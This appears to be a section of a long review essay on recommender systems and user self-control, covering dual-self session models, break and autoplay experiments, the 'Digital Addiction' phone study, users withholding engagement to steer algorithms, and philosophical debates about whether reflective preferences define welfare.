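The chips feed (p = 0.75, q = 0.5) and the salad feed (p = 0.5, q = 0.75) produce identical session lengths. Suppose the platform shows one break to users who swipe on after the first item. On both feeds 87.5 percent of users swipe on, because a user stops there only if neither self wants to continue. On the chips feed, 37.5 percent of all users swipe on even though their reflective selves want to stop (0.75 × 0.5), compared with 12.5 percent on the salad feed (0.5 × 0.25). If the break returns control completely to the reflective self, all of these users leave, which is 43 percent of those who see the break on the chips feed and 14 percent on the salad feed.

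These figures follow from the session model. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the reasoning but don't calculate the figures. The same method gives the results for later breaks.

| Break comes after item | Share of users who reach it, either feed | Leave at the break, chips | Leave at the break, salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 57% | 78% | 26% |
| 5 | 34% | 91% | 30% |
| 10 | 8% | 99% | 33% |

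A platform can recover p and q with an A/B test. If it shows everyone in the treatment group a break after the first item, the share who stop there is 1 − q, which is 50 percent for chips and 25 percent for salad. In the control group, which sees no break, the share who stop there is (1 − p)(1 − q), or 12.5 percent on both feeds. Dividing the control share by the treatment share gives 1 − p. The platform could then tell which feed was chips, but it still wouldn't know v̄ or W, so it couldn't tell how much either feed was worth.

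This analysis assumes that the break only hands the decision to the reflective self. Suppose that on the chips feed it works on only a third of the people in the overrun, and the rest tap through by reflex. Then 14 percent leave after the first item, 26 percent after the third and 30 percent after the fifth. A break that works perfectly on the salad feed gives the same numbers at every position. Conversely, if the break works perfectly on the salad feed but also irritates a third of the people who wanted more, so that they leave too, 43 percent leave after the first item and the salad feed looks like the chips feed.

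People's behavior after the break offers some help. On the salad feed with a perfect break, everyone who stays still wants more, and they see 5 more items on average. On the chips feed with the weak break, people who stay after a break at the third item see 4.3 more on average, and some of them are still in the overrun. But this comparison also assumes that the break doesn't change how people respond to later items.

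A more general result about hidden biases shows why experimenting isn't always enough. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from their outcomes. Her bias is in how she perceives outcomes rather than impulsiveness, but it creates a similar problem for an observer who sees only her choices. Suppose two options succeed 80 and 40 percent of the time and she fails to notice half of her successes. She will choose exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 40 and 20 percent of the time.

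The observer can then intervene by making an option fail several times in a row. This exposes confirmation bias, because a user who expects the option to succeed discounts its failures and keeps choosing it, while an unbiased user gives up on it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to tell the two apart reliably. But forced failures don't help identify the user who misses half of her successes, because she perceives failures correctly. An intervention helps only if the competing explanations predict different responses to it. A break meets this condition if its effect on each self is known, but not if its strength can take any value.

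Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that fabricated outcomes should be prohibited. A break is less disruptive and doesn't deceive anyone.

### Breaks as part of the feed

Some platforms let users add regular break reminders to their own feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, because a reminder neither tempts the user nor satisfies her interest. In their model, adding breaks mixes content sources, and the effect depends on what else is in the feed.

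Suppose a reminder takes up one slot in five, takes no time to read and always returns control to the user. With v̄ = 3 and W = 1, sessions on the chips feed fall from 5 items to 3.5, and the user's utility rises from 1 to 2.5. On the salad feed, sessions fall from 5 items to 4.7 and utility rises from 7 to 7.3. The larger drop in engagement therefore indicates the larger benefit to the user. A platform that tested reminders by engagement alone would reject them on both feeds, and more firmly on the chips feed, where they helped more.

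The result depends on the reminders being quick. If each took as long as an item, the chips user's utility would still rise, to 1.6, but the salad user's would fall to 6.2.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people add break reminders as a platform optimizes for engagement, the platform can infer that the added engagement is making users worse off. This assumes that people recognise when they are using the platform more than they want to and know that reminders exist. Allcott and colleagues note that most major platforms and devices already offer time limits, but that people rarely use them, partly because the settings are hard to find in the menus. Low take-up is therefore weak evidence that people don't need these tools.

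### Autoplay and embedded videos

Autoplay, which starts the next video without waiting for the user, has the opposite effect of a break. In the model, it raises p because it makes the reflective self less likely to regain control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a platform where autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of educational science videos. They conclude that the gossip is probably more moreish.

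How far this follows depends on how autoplay changes p. Suppose autoplay holds the user on a fifth of the occasions when her impulsive self would otherwise have let go. The average session then grows by 0.25/(1 − p) items, which is 1 item on the chips feed and half an item on the salad feed. If autoplay is equally strong on both feeds, the one with the larger increase is more moreish. But if it held users on a third of those occasions on the salad feed, perhaps because the videos followed each other more smoothly, sessions there would also grow by 1 item.

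The inference also assumes that autoplay does not change q or v̄. In the model every extra item is overrun, but some viewers may want the extra videos and stop earlier without autoplay only because choosing the next one is a nuisance. Switching autoplay off on YouTube also replaces the automatic next video with a menu, which lets the user pick the best of several options. A change in viewing then combines the effect of returning control with the effect of having a choice.

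Embedded media, such as a video a friend shares in a chat, reach users who haven't chosen to open the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if much of the traffic for one type of content comes this way, the content is probably very moreish, since people watch it when it reaches them but don't go looking for it.

In the session model, a high share of embedded traffic shows only that people don't think the content is worth a visit. The length of the embedded sessions shows whether moreishness is the reason. If v̄ = 3, q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a visit has negative value, so the user never opens the app for this content. If a shared video puts her in the feed anyway, she leaves at the first chance, but she sees 10 items on average before that chance comes and ends up about 4.5 worse off. Dull content with v̄ = 0.5 and p = 0.1 also gets no direct visits, but sessions that start from shared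 links average only 1.1 items.

The assumption here is that sharing bypasses the first decision and changes nothing else. But a clip picked by a friend may be worth more than an average item, and the user may never have visited only because she hadn't heard of the content. Kleinberg and colleagues say that conclusions from all these designs rest on the designer's intuition about what the design does, which the data can't supply.

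### Limits and bonuses on two thousand phones

The best field evidence of this kind comes from "Digital Addiction" (Allcott and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2022). In this experiment, people set time limits on apps in advance, rather than being asked mid-session whether they wanted to continue. The study's software closed an app when they reached their limit, and the researchers measured how much use fell.

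Allcott and colleagues recruited participants in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that gave no hint of the research question. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app built for the study, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. Of the 2,053 people who reached the point where the treatments began, 1,938 finished the twelve-week study. The researchers randomized two treatments independently:

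- **Limits.** Sixty percent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so nobody could relax a limit on the spur of the moment by editing it.
- **Bonus.** A quarter of participants received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the six apps during one three-week period. They knew about it three weeks beforehand.

People who could set limits used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than people who couldn't, or 16 percent less. They had no financial reason to set limits, yet 78 percent set ones that constrained their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. On average they gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. A person with a single set of preferences would pay nothing for the power to restrict herself, so these choices are evidence of a conflict between selves and some awareness of it.

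The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while it was in effect. Its main purpose was to measure how use responds to price and how much of a temporary reduction persists through habit.

The structural model uses these effects to estimate temptation. Before a period begins, a person values x hours of use at u(x). During the period, she chooses as if they were worth u(x) + γx, where γ is the temptation per hour. Temptation therefore acts like a discount of γ dollars on each hour, so the response to the bonus is needed to interpret the effect of the limits. As a rough calculation that ignores habit, if a bonus of $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes and removing temptation reduces it by 22, temptation is worth about a dollar an hour.

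Participants also forecast their own use, and the researchers offered some of them $5 and others $1 if a randomly chosen forecast came within 15 minutes of their actual use. Errors in these forecasts measure only the temptation that participants failed to foresee, so participants could underestimate their use by only 4 percent even though self-control problems caused a far larger share of it.

The effect of the limits alone suggests that self-control problems add 22 minutes a day. The headline estimate is higher, at 48 minutes or 31 percent of use, because the model includes habit formation, so removing temptation would reduce use more in the long run than the limits did in twelve weeks. More than half of the estimate therefore comes from the model of habit, which assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate.

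The estimated share could also be too low, because Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed all temptation. People could set generous limits or extend them, and if some temptation remained, the true share would be higher. The model also leaves out the effect of one person's use on her friends' use. The researchers say that most alternative assumptions imply larger self-control problems.

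Some of the demand for limits could reflect a wish to please the researchers, or error, as Carrera and co-authors found for other commitment schemes. Allcott and colleagues reply that participants kept their limits for twelve weeks, and that the people who used them most also reported the most addictive behaviour. However, the surveys guided participants to set limits that matched their stated ideal use, and the researchers think that simply offering the feature would have had less effect.

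The effect varied widely around the average. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The estimate also pools six very different apps, including web browsers, so it can't show which feeds people use more than they would choose to.

The brief takes its 31 percent figure from the same 2020 data, so it isn't a replication. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raises the estimate, and participants under 30 responded much like the rest, but these are checks within one study. An earlier, smaller experiment by Hoong, with different participants, also encouraged people to adopt self-control tools and found signs of significant self-control problems, which supports the direction of the result more than its size.

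One part of the design resembles the break in the session model. When an app reached its limit, the researchers let some participants extend the limit immediately, made others wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and allowed the rest no extension. If temptation fades quickly, even a 2-minute wait should return the decision to the reflective self. The comparison could show how strong a break has to be to return control, which the inference from breaks has to assume. The brief describes this as ongoing work and gives no results.

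### Breaks that keep people coming back

A platform may also add breaks for its own benefit. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* describes an algorithm that decides how often to interrupt each user so as to maximize her long-run engagement. The algorithm is based on a predator-prey model from ecology, with engagement as the predator and the user's interest as the prey. Too much engagement depletes her interest, and breaks let it recover.

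In the long run, if a share b of the user's requests meets with a break instead of an item, she turns to the platform at the rate

K × [1/(1 − b)] × [1 − c/(1 − b)].

K is a constant for each user, and c compares how fast their engagement fades on its own with how strongly good recommendations reinforce it. The best share of breaks is 1 − 2c if c is below one half and zero otherwise, so the algorithm interrupts some users often and others never.

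For a user with c = 0.25, the formula recommends a break half of the time. Her rate of requests rises by a third, from 0.75K to K, but half of those requests now return a break, so the rate at which she sees items falls by a third, from 0.75K to 0.5K. Whether she is better off depends on what the items are worth and what else she could do with her time, and the objective includes neither. The researchers assume that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected but don't test this.

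In the session model, maximizing engagement can leave a user worse off than she would be with more breaks. A user with v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5 stays away because p is 0.9. If instant, fully effective breaks fill one slot in nine, she becomes just willing to visit, sees 6 items on average and gains nothing. A platform that maximizes engagement would add no more breaks, since they would shorten her sessions. If breaks filled half the slots, she would see 2.8 items on average and gain 3.2.

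The algorithm estimates c from small experiments with different break rates. In a test that combined real film ratings with simulated behaviour, the algorithm raised long-run engagement by 6.0 percent over a system with no breaks, compared with 2.1 percent for choosing the best of the rates already tried. The simulated users followed a version of the same equations, so the test shows that the method can find a good schedule if people behave this way.

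### When the recommender learns from the experiment

A break works as an instrument only if the feed stays the same during the measurement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform in which the feed changed. To reduce late-night viewing, the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to sleep, making these reminders more likely to appear in treated users' feeds between 1 and 5 a.m.

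Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18 percent. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform withdrew the boost. Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned during the campaign. It had been showing some users little celebrity content, so it had little evidence about whether they liked it. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system kept recommending more celebrity content. The week of extra viewing could also have formed a habit, but the later changes in what the feed showed point to the recommender as the cause.

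The reminders also failed as breaks. A break is supposed to be an item with low moreishness, and a celebrity video may not have that property. If a platform had treated the experiment as a test of its content, it would have seen people stay after the interruption and concluded that their reflective selves wanted more.

Luo and colleagues describe the change as the system correcting a mistaken estimate of what users like and matching content to them better. That may be right, but the evidence is behavioural, and the same rise would follow if celebrity videos were harder to stop watching at two in the morning than the videos they replaced. The platform ran the campaign because it thought people should be asleep by then.

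A platform using breaks to measure moreishness would have to keep users' responses to them out of the recommender's training data until the experiment ended. Otherwise, when users tap through a break, the recommender would learn to show them more of whatever came before it, and their feed would change during the experiment.

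## Users who withhold engagement to steer the algorithm

Users can also steer a recommender by changing the responses it learns from. Someone might skip a video she would have enjoyed to avoid a feed full of similar ones, giving up a small reward now for better recommendations later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, by Ali Shirali, analyzes when this strategy is worthwhile for a user whose impulsive self decides how long she stays.

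### A game in which users commit first

In each round of a session, the algorithm recommends an item and the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with it. Shirali treats everything that happens between one reflective decision and the next as a single item. The user's reward from each item already accounts for the time she is likely to lose on it. The platform's payoff depends only on how long she engages.

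A user's type is what she wants from a session, and it differs between users. The platform doesn't know a user's type at the start, but it knows how common each type is and how often each type engages with each item. It updates its estimate of her type by Bayes' rule after every round. Suppose half of all users want item b and accept item a 30 percent of the time, while the other half always accept a. If a new user accepts a, the probability that she wants b falls from 50 to 23 percent. If she refuses a, it rises to 100 percent.

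Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here users commit to how often they will engage with each kind of item, and the algorithm responds with the recommendations that produce the most engagement. In equilibrium, no type of user can do better by changing its strategy while the other types keep theirs.

Shirali solves the game for two kinds of item. Everyone engages longer with item a than with item b, but some users get more out of b. In his first example, a listener opens a music service while working and wants calm music (b). She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting (a). She picks the first track and autoplay supplies the rest. The length of engagement is the number of tracks that play before she chooses something else. In the evening, she may want to hear the singer for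 hours, and she would then be a different type of user.

His second example is a chatbot whose maker charges for each call to it. A student may benefit from a long educational conversation, so her interests match the maker's, but an engineer who needs a quick answer would prefer a short one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that keeps offering emotional validation may keep a patient talking longer while delaying her progress.

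To put numbers on the music example, suppose that in the session model the calm music has p = 0, q = 0.5, v̄ = 3 and W = 1. It then holds the working listener for 2 tracks on average and is worth 4 to her. The singer's songs have p = 2/3 and v̄ = 3.5, so they hold her for 4 tracks on average. She gains 5 from the tracks she wants and loses 2 from the overrun, so the songs are worth 3 to her.

If she accepts whatever comes on, the platform gets 4 tracks from the singer and 2 from calm music, so it has no reason to play calm music even if it knows exactly who she is. To change that, she has to accept the singer less than half the time. Each refusal lowers what the platform gets from the singer and shows it what she wants, but she loses the 3 she would have gained by accepting.

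### The steerable set

Whether she has to pay that cost depends on the other users, because the platform chooses its first recommendation before it has learned anything about her. Write L(a) and L(b) for the expected lengths of engagement, f(a) and f(b) for the rates at which a type of user accepts each item, and D for how much the platform values each round relative to the one before. Each type then pulls the platform towards a by

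h = (1 − D)/[(1 − D·f(a))(1 − D·f(b))] × [f(a)L(a) − f(b)L(b)].

Shirali proves that the algorithm's best response is to recommend a if the average of h over all types, weighted by their current probabilities, is at least zero and b otherwise.

A working listener who always refuses the singer has h = −L(b) = −2. If the platform wrongly starts her on the singer, it loses one round of calm music and then switches. A relaxing listener who prefers the singer but accepts everything has h = [L(a) − L(b)]/(1 − D), which is 20 if D is 0.9. If the platform wrongly starts her on calm music, it loses 2 tracks in every round, because she never refuses and the platform never switches. One relaxing listener counts as much as ten working ones, so the platform starts with calm music only if working listeners make up at least 10/11 of its audience, or about 91 percent. If it cared only about the current round,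 half would be enough.

The steerable set is the set of rates at which working listeners can accept the singer and still have the platform start with calm music. Let s be their share of the audience and m the combined pull of everyone else towards the singer. When m isn't negative, the set contains every rate x below L(b)/L(a) that satisfies

x ≤ [s·L(b) − m]/[s·L(a) − D·m],

and it is empty if s·L(b) is less than m. With the same numbers, and relaxing listeners who accept everything, their share of the audience determines how much freedom the others have.

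| Share of relaxing listeners | Highest rate at which working listeners can accept the singer |
|---|---|
| 0% | just under 50% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 8% | 11% |
| 9.1% | 0% |
| more | no rate is low enough |

If working listeners' steerable set isn't empty, they lose nothing by steering. The platform knows that they would refuse the singer often enough to make her unprofitable, so it starts with calm music and they never have to refuse. Each type's steerable set also depends on what the other types do, so people with opposite tastes make steering harder for each other even though they never interact.

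### How far ahead she must look

When the steerable set is empty, the platform starts with the singer and the working listener has to decide whether refusing is worth it. Let r(a) and r(b) be her rewards, and let δ be how much she values each round relative to the one before. If she always accepts the singer, she gets

r(a)/(1 − δ).

If she refuses, she gets nothing in the first round. The platform then switches to calm music for good, because in the model only people who want b ever refuse a, and they always accept b. Her total is

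δ·r(b)/(1 − δ).

Refusing is better if δ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this in terms of her effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the number of rounds she takes into account. She refuses only if

1/(1 − δ) > r(b)/[r(b) − r(a)].

If calm music gives the user a reward of 4 and the singer gives 3, her horizon has to be longer than 4 rounds for refusing the singer to be worthwhile. If the singer gives 3.8, it has to be longer than 20. Refusing also breaks even at 4 and 20 rounds if she doesn't discount the future at all. Over 4 rounds, for example, she gets 12 by accepting the singer every time, and 12 by refusing once and then hearing calm music three times.

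Refusing only some of the time is never better than both always refusing and never refusing. If the horizon is long enough to make refusal worthwhile, she should refuse from the start, because every round in which she accepts the singer delays the switch. If the horizon is too short, every refusal leaves her worse off. The same rule applies when she comes across the first item by chance instead of getting it from the algorithm.

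A listener whose horizon is too short behaves exactly as the platform would like, even though she moves first in the game. Over 100 rounds she gets 300, while someone who refused once would get 396, and the gap grows with every round. Shirali calls the required horizon the burden of alignment. It is longest when b is only slightly better than a, which is also when she loses least per round by giving in. With rewards of 4 and 3.8, a listener who never refused would get 380 over 100 rounds, compared with 396 for one who refused once.

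How tempting the singer is affects the condition only through her reward. Temptation affects whether the platform starts with the singer, but once it has, the listener compares only what the two kinds of music are worth to her.

### A button with a small cost

Shirali then lets the user show disinterest in an item by making a small effort c that the platform can observe, such as an extra click. The effort gives her no direct benefit, but it lets her reveal her type and still get some of the item's reward. Otherwise, she could reveal her type only by giving up the item.

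She can't accept the singer every time, however. A platform that maximizes engagement would learn from the click that she prefers calm music and would go on playing the singer, who still holds her twice as long. She has to keep her acceptance rate just below L(b)/L(a), which is one half here. In the first round she therefore gets about half of the singer's reward and pays c, and the platform then switches. Refusing no longer has to do both jobs, because the click reveals her type and the lower acceptance rate makes the singer unprofitable. The required horizon falls to

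[r(b) − r(a)·L(b)/L(a) + c]/[r(b) − r(a)].

With rewards of 4 and 3 and a cost of 0.3, this is 4 − 1.5 + 0.3, or 2.8 rounds instead of 4. The table shows how the result changes with the length of engagement when the cost stays at 0.3.

| | Horizon needed, rewards 4 and 3 | Horizon needed, rewards 4 and 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 4 | 20 |
| Button, a holds her 1.25 times as long as b | 1.9 | 6.3 |
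| Button, twice as long | 2.8 | 12 |
| Button, 5 times as long | 3.7 | 17.7 |
| Button, 10 times as long | 4 | 19.6 |

The button helps least against the most tempting content. If the singer holds her attention ten times as long as calm music does, she can accept the singer only one time in ten, and the 0.3 she gains from doing so barely makes up for the click.

The formula also implies that the less effort the button takes, the better. Shirali assumes that users make this effort only for items they also engage with rarely enough to discourage the platform from showing them. But real users press buttons by accident or in passing annoyance, and if many did so, a click would be less informative.

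### What the user and the platform have to know

In the model, users know their rewards. A listener who ignores the overrun would value the singer at 5 instead of 3, so she would prefer the singer to calm music, which is worth 4. If she steered the platform at all, she would steer it towards the singer. So foreseeing how the algorithm will respond doesn't help a user who misjudges what its recommendations are worth to her.

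The model also gives the reflective self complete control over whether to engage, which is a demanding assumption for a feed that starts the next video automatically. If the impulsive self overruled half of the working listener's refusals, she would accept the singer at least half of the time, and the platform would never have a reason to switch. If an item held her attention ten times as long as the alternative, overruling one refusal in ten would be enough. Users therefore have to refuse more reliably when content is very tempting, which is probably when refusing is hardest.

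In the model, the algorithm has each type's acceptance rate for each item. Shirali acknowledges that platforms don't observe these rates directly, but argues that they have enough data and computing power to infer them. The algorithm doesn't need information about what users value to serve calm music to the working listener, because her refusals have made calm music the more profitable choice. This avoids the problem that welfare can't be identified from engagement data, but only for users who refuse often enough.

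Steering takes more refusals when the platform is less certain what they mean. Many people skip a song because the phone rings, and a platform that allowed for this would not change its recommendations after one skip. If it needed three refusals before switching, the working listener would break even after 12 rounds instead of 4.

The equilibrium also treats all users of a type as a single player, so the working listeners change their strategy together and the algorithm responds to the new pattern. If one listener began refusing the singer while others like her kept accepting, the platform would have no reason to interpret her refusals correctly. Shirali doesn't model how a group would arrive at a common strategy or how the platform would learn it.

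### When the platform commits first

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, reverse the order of moves. The platform first commits to a rule for turning behaviour into recommendations. New users then consume a varied selection of content, and the platform uses what they consumed to decide what to show them later. The platform and its users have the same goals, and no user has an impulsive self. The harm arises because the platform takes users' behaviour at face value when they are trying to influence its recommendations.

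In their main example, minority and majority users both enjoy mainstream content, and each group also has its own content that the other dislikes. Suppose everyone likes 90 percent of mainstream items, minority users like 90 percent of their own group's items, and the later phase counts twice as much as the first. If a minority user consumes all the mainstream items she likes in the first phase, she has a 19 percent chance of consuming some of them and none of her own group's. The platform would then classify her as a majority user and show her content she dislikes. This risk reduces her utility by about 0.35 on average, while the mainstream items add 0.30, so she avoids them altogether.

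In Haupt and colleagues' example, minority users also consume everything aimed at their group, including items they dislike. This gains them nothing in the example as written, because the platform already shows minority content to anyone who has consumed neither mainstream nor majority items. But some of the TikTok users they surveyed report watching videos they don't care for to get more of that kind.

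They prove that, with two types of user, this behaviour harms the group itself. Minority users who act more stereotypically than they feel make the platform overestimate how distinctive their tastes are, and each of them would be at least as well off if the others behaved naturally. One remedy is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises to ignore what people do with certain content. In the example, minority users could then enjoy mainstream items freely, but the platform would have less evidence of their type, so its later recommendations would be worse. Explicit feedback, such as following a creator or asking to see less of something, avoids the conflict because users can provide it without giving up anything they enjoy, and Shirali's button works for a similar reason.

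### Whether people do this

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users on Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2022 and January 2023. About 60 percent said they did something to influence their future feed. When asked what would change if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, 9 said they would watch more of the content they now avoid to keep it from clogging their feeds. Like the working listener, these people withhold engagement from content they want. The sample was small and older than TikTok's audience, and the answers don't show how often people hold back or whether it works.

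*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that data from strategic users depend on the algorithm as well as the content. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this in a randomized experiment with a music player they built. They analysed 657 participants, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random whatever the participants did, so any difference in behaviour came from what the researchers told them.

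Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no such information. Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time did.

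Expecting recommendations also changed behaviour. Participants who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for about a fifth less time. In Shirali's terms, they had a longer horizon and gave up some listening to teach the algorithm. The effect on ratings was larger for people who used music services more than once a week, who presumably had more to gain from good recommendations. They rated 4.7 more songs, against 1.5 for less frequent users.

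Cen and colleagues consider whether participants were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. This could explain why people told about likes used them more. It is less convincing for the participants who expected recommendations, because they clicked more on parts of the player that the instructions never mentioned, and each of them saw only one version of the study's purpose.

Participants who wanted to influence the algorithm relied mostly on buttons and quick skips. Those told that listening time mattered varied it somewhat more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This gives some support to Shirali's view that a separate, low-effort signal is easier to use than a change in consumption. However, the songs were not chosen to be tempting, and participants had nothing else to do during the few minutes the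 experiment took. The experiment therefore shows that people look ahead, but not that they can refuse content their impulsive selves want.

In a survey after the experiment, about 47 percent of participants described influencing the algorithms on platforms they use. Some said they don't "like" songs they enjoy because the service might then play too many similar ones, and others keep several accounts or use private browsing. The 47 percent is a rough average, since the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether any of these tactics improve recommendations.

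If strategic behaviour is common, it makes A/B tests even harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that users of a new algorithm might click "like" more often because they are trying to correct its recommendations. A platform that counted the likes would conclude that the new algorithm was better.

### Asking in words

A user could also tell the platform directly what she wants. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets people type requests, such as one for respectful posts from another point of view. A language model judges how well items fit these requests, and a smaller model learns to imitate its judgements quickly enough to search a whole catalogue. The system adds the predicted fit to the usual engagement score, weighted by how much the request should count. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied than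 with traditional controls, and their engagement didn't fall. Films are an easy case, though, since people usually choose them with some thought.

A typed request takes a little effort and doesn't require the user to give up any content, so it resembles Shirali's button. Users can also express much more in a request than with a click. But Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use the controls platforms already offer, and that these controls often have little effect when used. The platform also usually chooses how much weight a request gets, typically through A/B tests. If it judges those tests by engagement, a request for calm music would count for little as long as the singer's songs held the listener longer and the listener kept accepting them.

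## Whether the reflective self's judgement is the user's welfare

When a listener types a request for calm music, she tells the platform what she wants on reflection, but this doesn't settle whether that judgement should count for more than her enjoyment of the singer. The session model assumes it should, because it counts every item in the overrun as worthless to the user, even if she laughed at it.

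### Why the reflective self might have the last word

One argument comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another video, and second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this distinction to recommender systems. In one of its examples, a woman who became a lawyer to please her parents wants the job enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter. Brown holds that people live authentically, in one sense of the word, when they act on desires they endorse. On this view, someone who keeps scrolling against her own wishes resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whom he called a "passive bystander to the forces that move him".

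Brown adds that behaviour doesn't show which desires a user endorses. Someone who stays on a video for twelve seconds may want more like it, may hate it, or may have stopped scrolling because her spouse was talking to her.

People also act as if they side with their reflective selves. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants gave up money to keep a feature that limited their own use. Anwar and colleagues argue that if a platform let new users choose between an engagement-based system and the one they propose, users would always choose the proposed system, because it serves the goals of the self that is choosing. They liken their approach to libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards better choices but leaves them free to choose otherwise. They deny that it imposes any values on users, arguing that a platform has to serve one self or the other.

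The argument about new users depends on when the platform asks them to choose a system. Someone signing up is not in the middle of a feed, so the reflective self answers for both selves. If the platform asked her just after a gripping video, she could choose the other system under the same model. Similarly, paying for a limit shows that a person's preferences conflict over time and that she tried to restrict her later choices, but not that her earlier preferences were right.

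### What reflection may leave out or distort

Momentary pleasure is the most obvious omission. Fudenberg and Levine's model counts it in full, because the patient self and the short-run selves value the present moment in the same way, whereas the session model counts it only if the reflective self values it. If a nurse watches silly videos for half an hour after a hard shift and her reflective self has had enough after ten minutes, the session model treats the other twenty minutes as a pure loss.

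Reflective answers may also express what a person thinks she ought to enjoy. On the salad feed, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.75, a user wants 4 of the 5 items she sees on average. Suppose she believes a serious person would have stopped after 2, and says in a survey that she wanted only 2. Her answer implies that she overran by 3 items, the average on the chips feed. Session lengths can't reveal the error because they are identical on the two feeds. The platform would estimate her utility at 1 when it is 7. A break might reveal the error, since fewer people leave at a break on the salad feed than on the chips feed, unless the break made her feel guilty enough to leave.

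A more basic objection is that the user may have no settled preferences to recover. Behavioural economists often treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method implicitly relies on a picture of a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they find implausible as psychology and as philosophy.

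The dual-self models are open to this criticism. The session model has a far-sighted self and an impulsive self that can override its decisions. Anwar and colleagues estimate how much temptation contributes to a user's ratings, remove that contribution, and treat the rest as her real preference.

Much of the dispute is about whether people's true preferences must be the same in every context. The critics deny that they must, as *Permissible preference purification* (2023) explains. A user might want documentaries on Sunday morning and cat videos on Friday night without being wrong on either occasion. If so, a platform that used her Sunday answers to correct her Friday viewing would only be replacing one real preference with another.

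The models can accommodate part of this objection. In the session model, p, q and v̄ can take different values on Fridays and Sundays, provided that on each occasion there is a fact about what the user would want without the pull of the content. The objection defeats the models only if there is no such fact. Even if there is one, the objection affects which evidence to trust. A break on Friday night elicits the user's judgement at that time, whereas a user surveyed on Sunday may judge Friday's session by Sunday's standards.

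### How the modellers reply

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly take the perspective of the long-run self and treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. Their theorems assume this and provide no evidence for it. They also deny that every appeal to impulse is harmful. In their third example, some moreishness raises the user's utility, but only because the content's value to the reflective self rises with it, and the impulsive self's enjoyment is still not counted.

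Anwar and colleagues do not specify what enrichment is. If a user endorses an evening of cat videos, their enrichment is high, and the objection about pleasure is much weaker.

A platform faces the same difficulty when it measures enrichment. A user's long-term benefit and stated preference can rank the same two films differently, but the estimation procedure can use only her ratings to separate enrichment from the pull that drives her clicks. If guilt lowers her ratings of cat videos, it also lowers their estimated enrichment. Behavioural economists in general have no agreed account of what a purified preference is, beyond some corrected version of people's actual preferences.

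### Reflective judgements that change

Two papers from 2026 raise the further problem that using a platform may change the judgement by which the models evaluate it. Brown cites research showing that people form some preferences only when asked about them. The lawyer's discontent might have begun when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. A survey question could have the same effect, and the platform would then record a judgement that didn't exist before the survey.

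Recommendations can also help people find out what they want. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". A system that showed her only what she asked for would probably not have recommended these. The recommendations prompted a question that she then answered herself. This is a reason not to discard behavioural data, which may contain evidence of preferences that the user hasn't yet recognised.

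Users can also draw the wrong conclusion about themselves from their recommendations. In an invented case, a progressive Muslim woman sees a lot of conservative religious content and decides that she must be behaving like a conservative. She distances herself from her family, though the platform may have chosen the content because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations. A survey could first tell a user that she often engages with content popular in a certain group, then ask whether she wants more of it.

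In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Kristina Lerman separates what people do from what they prefer and what they value, and warns that exposure to algorithms may reshape their values. If a year on the salad feed raises the average worth of an item to the user from 1.5 to 3, with W at 1, a visit is worth 1 by her old standard and 7 by her new one. If the feed caused the change, her approval of the feed is weak evidence that it is good for her. Her old standard wasn't necessarily better, though, since people also learn to like good things.

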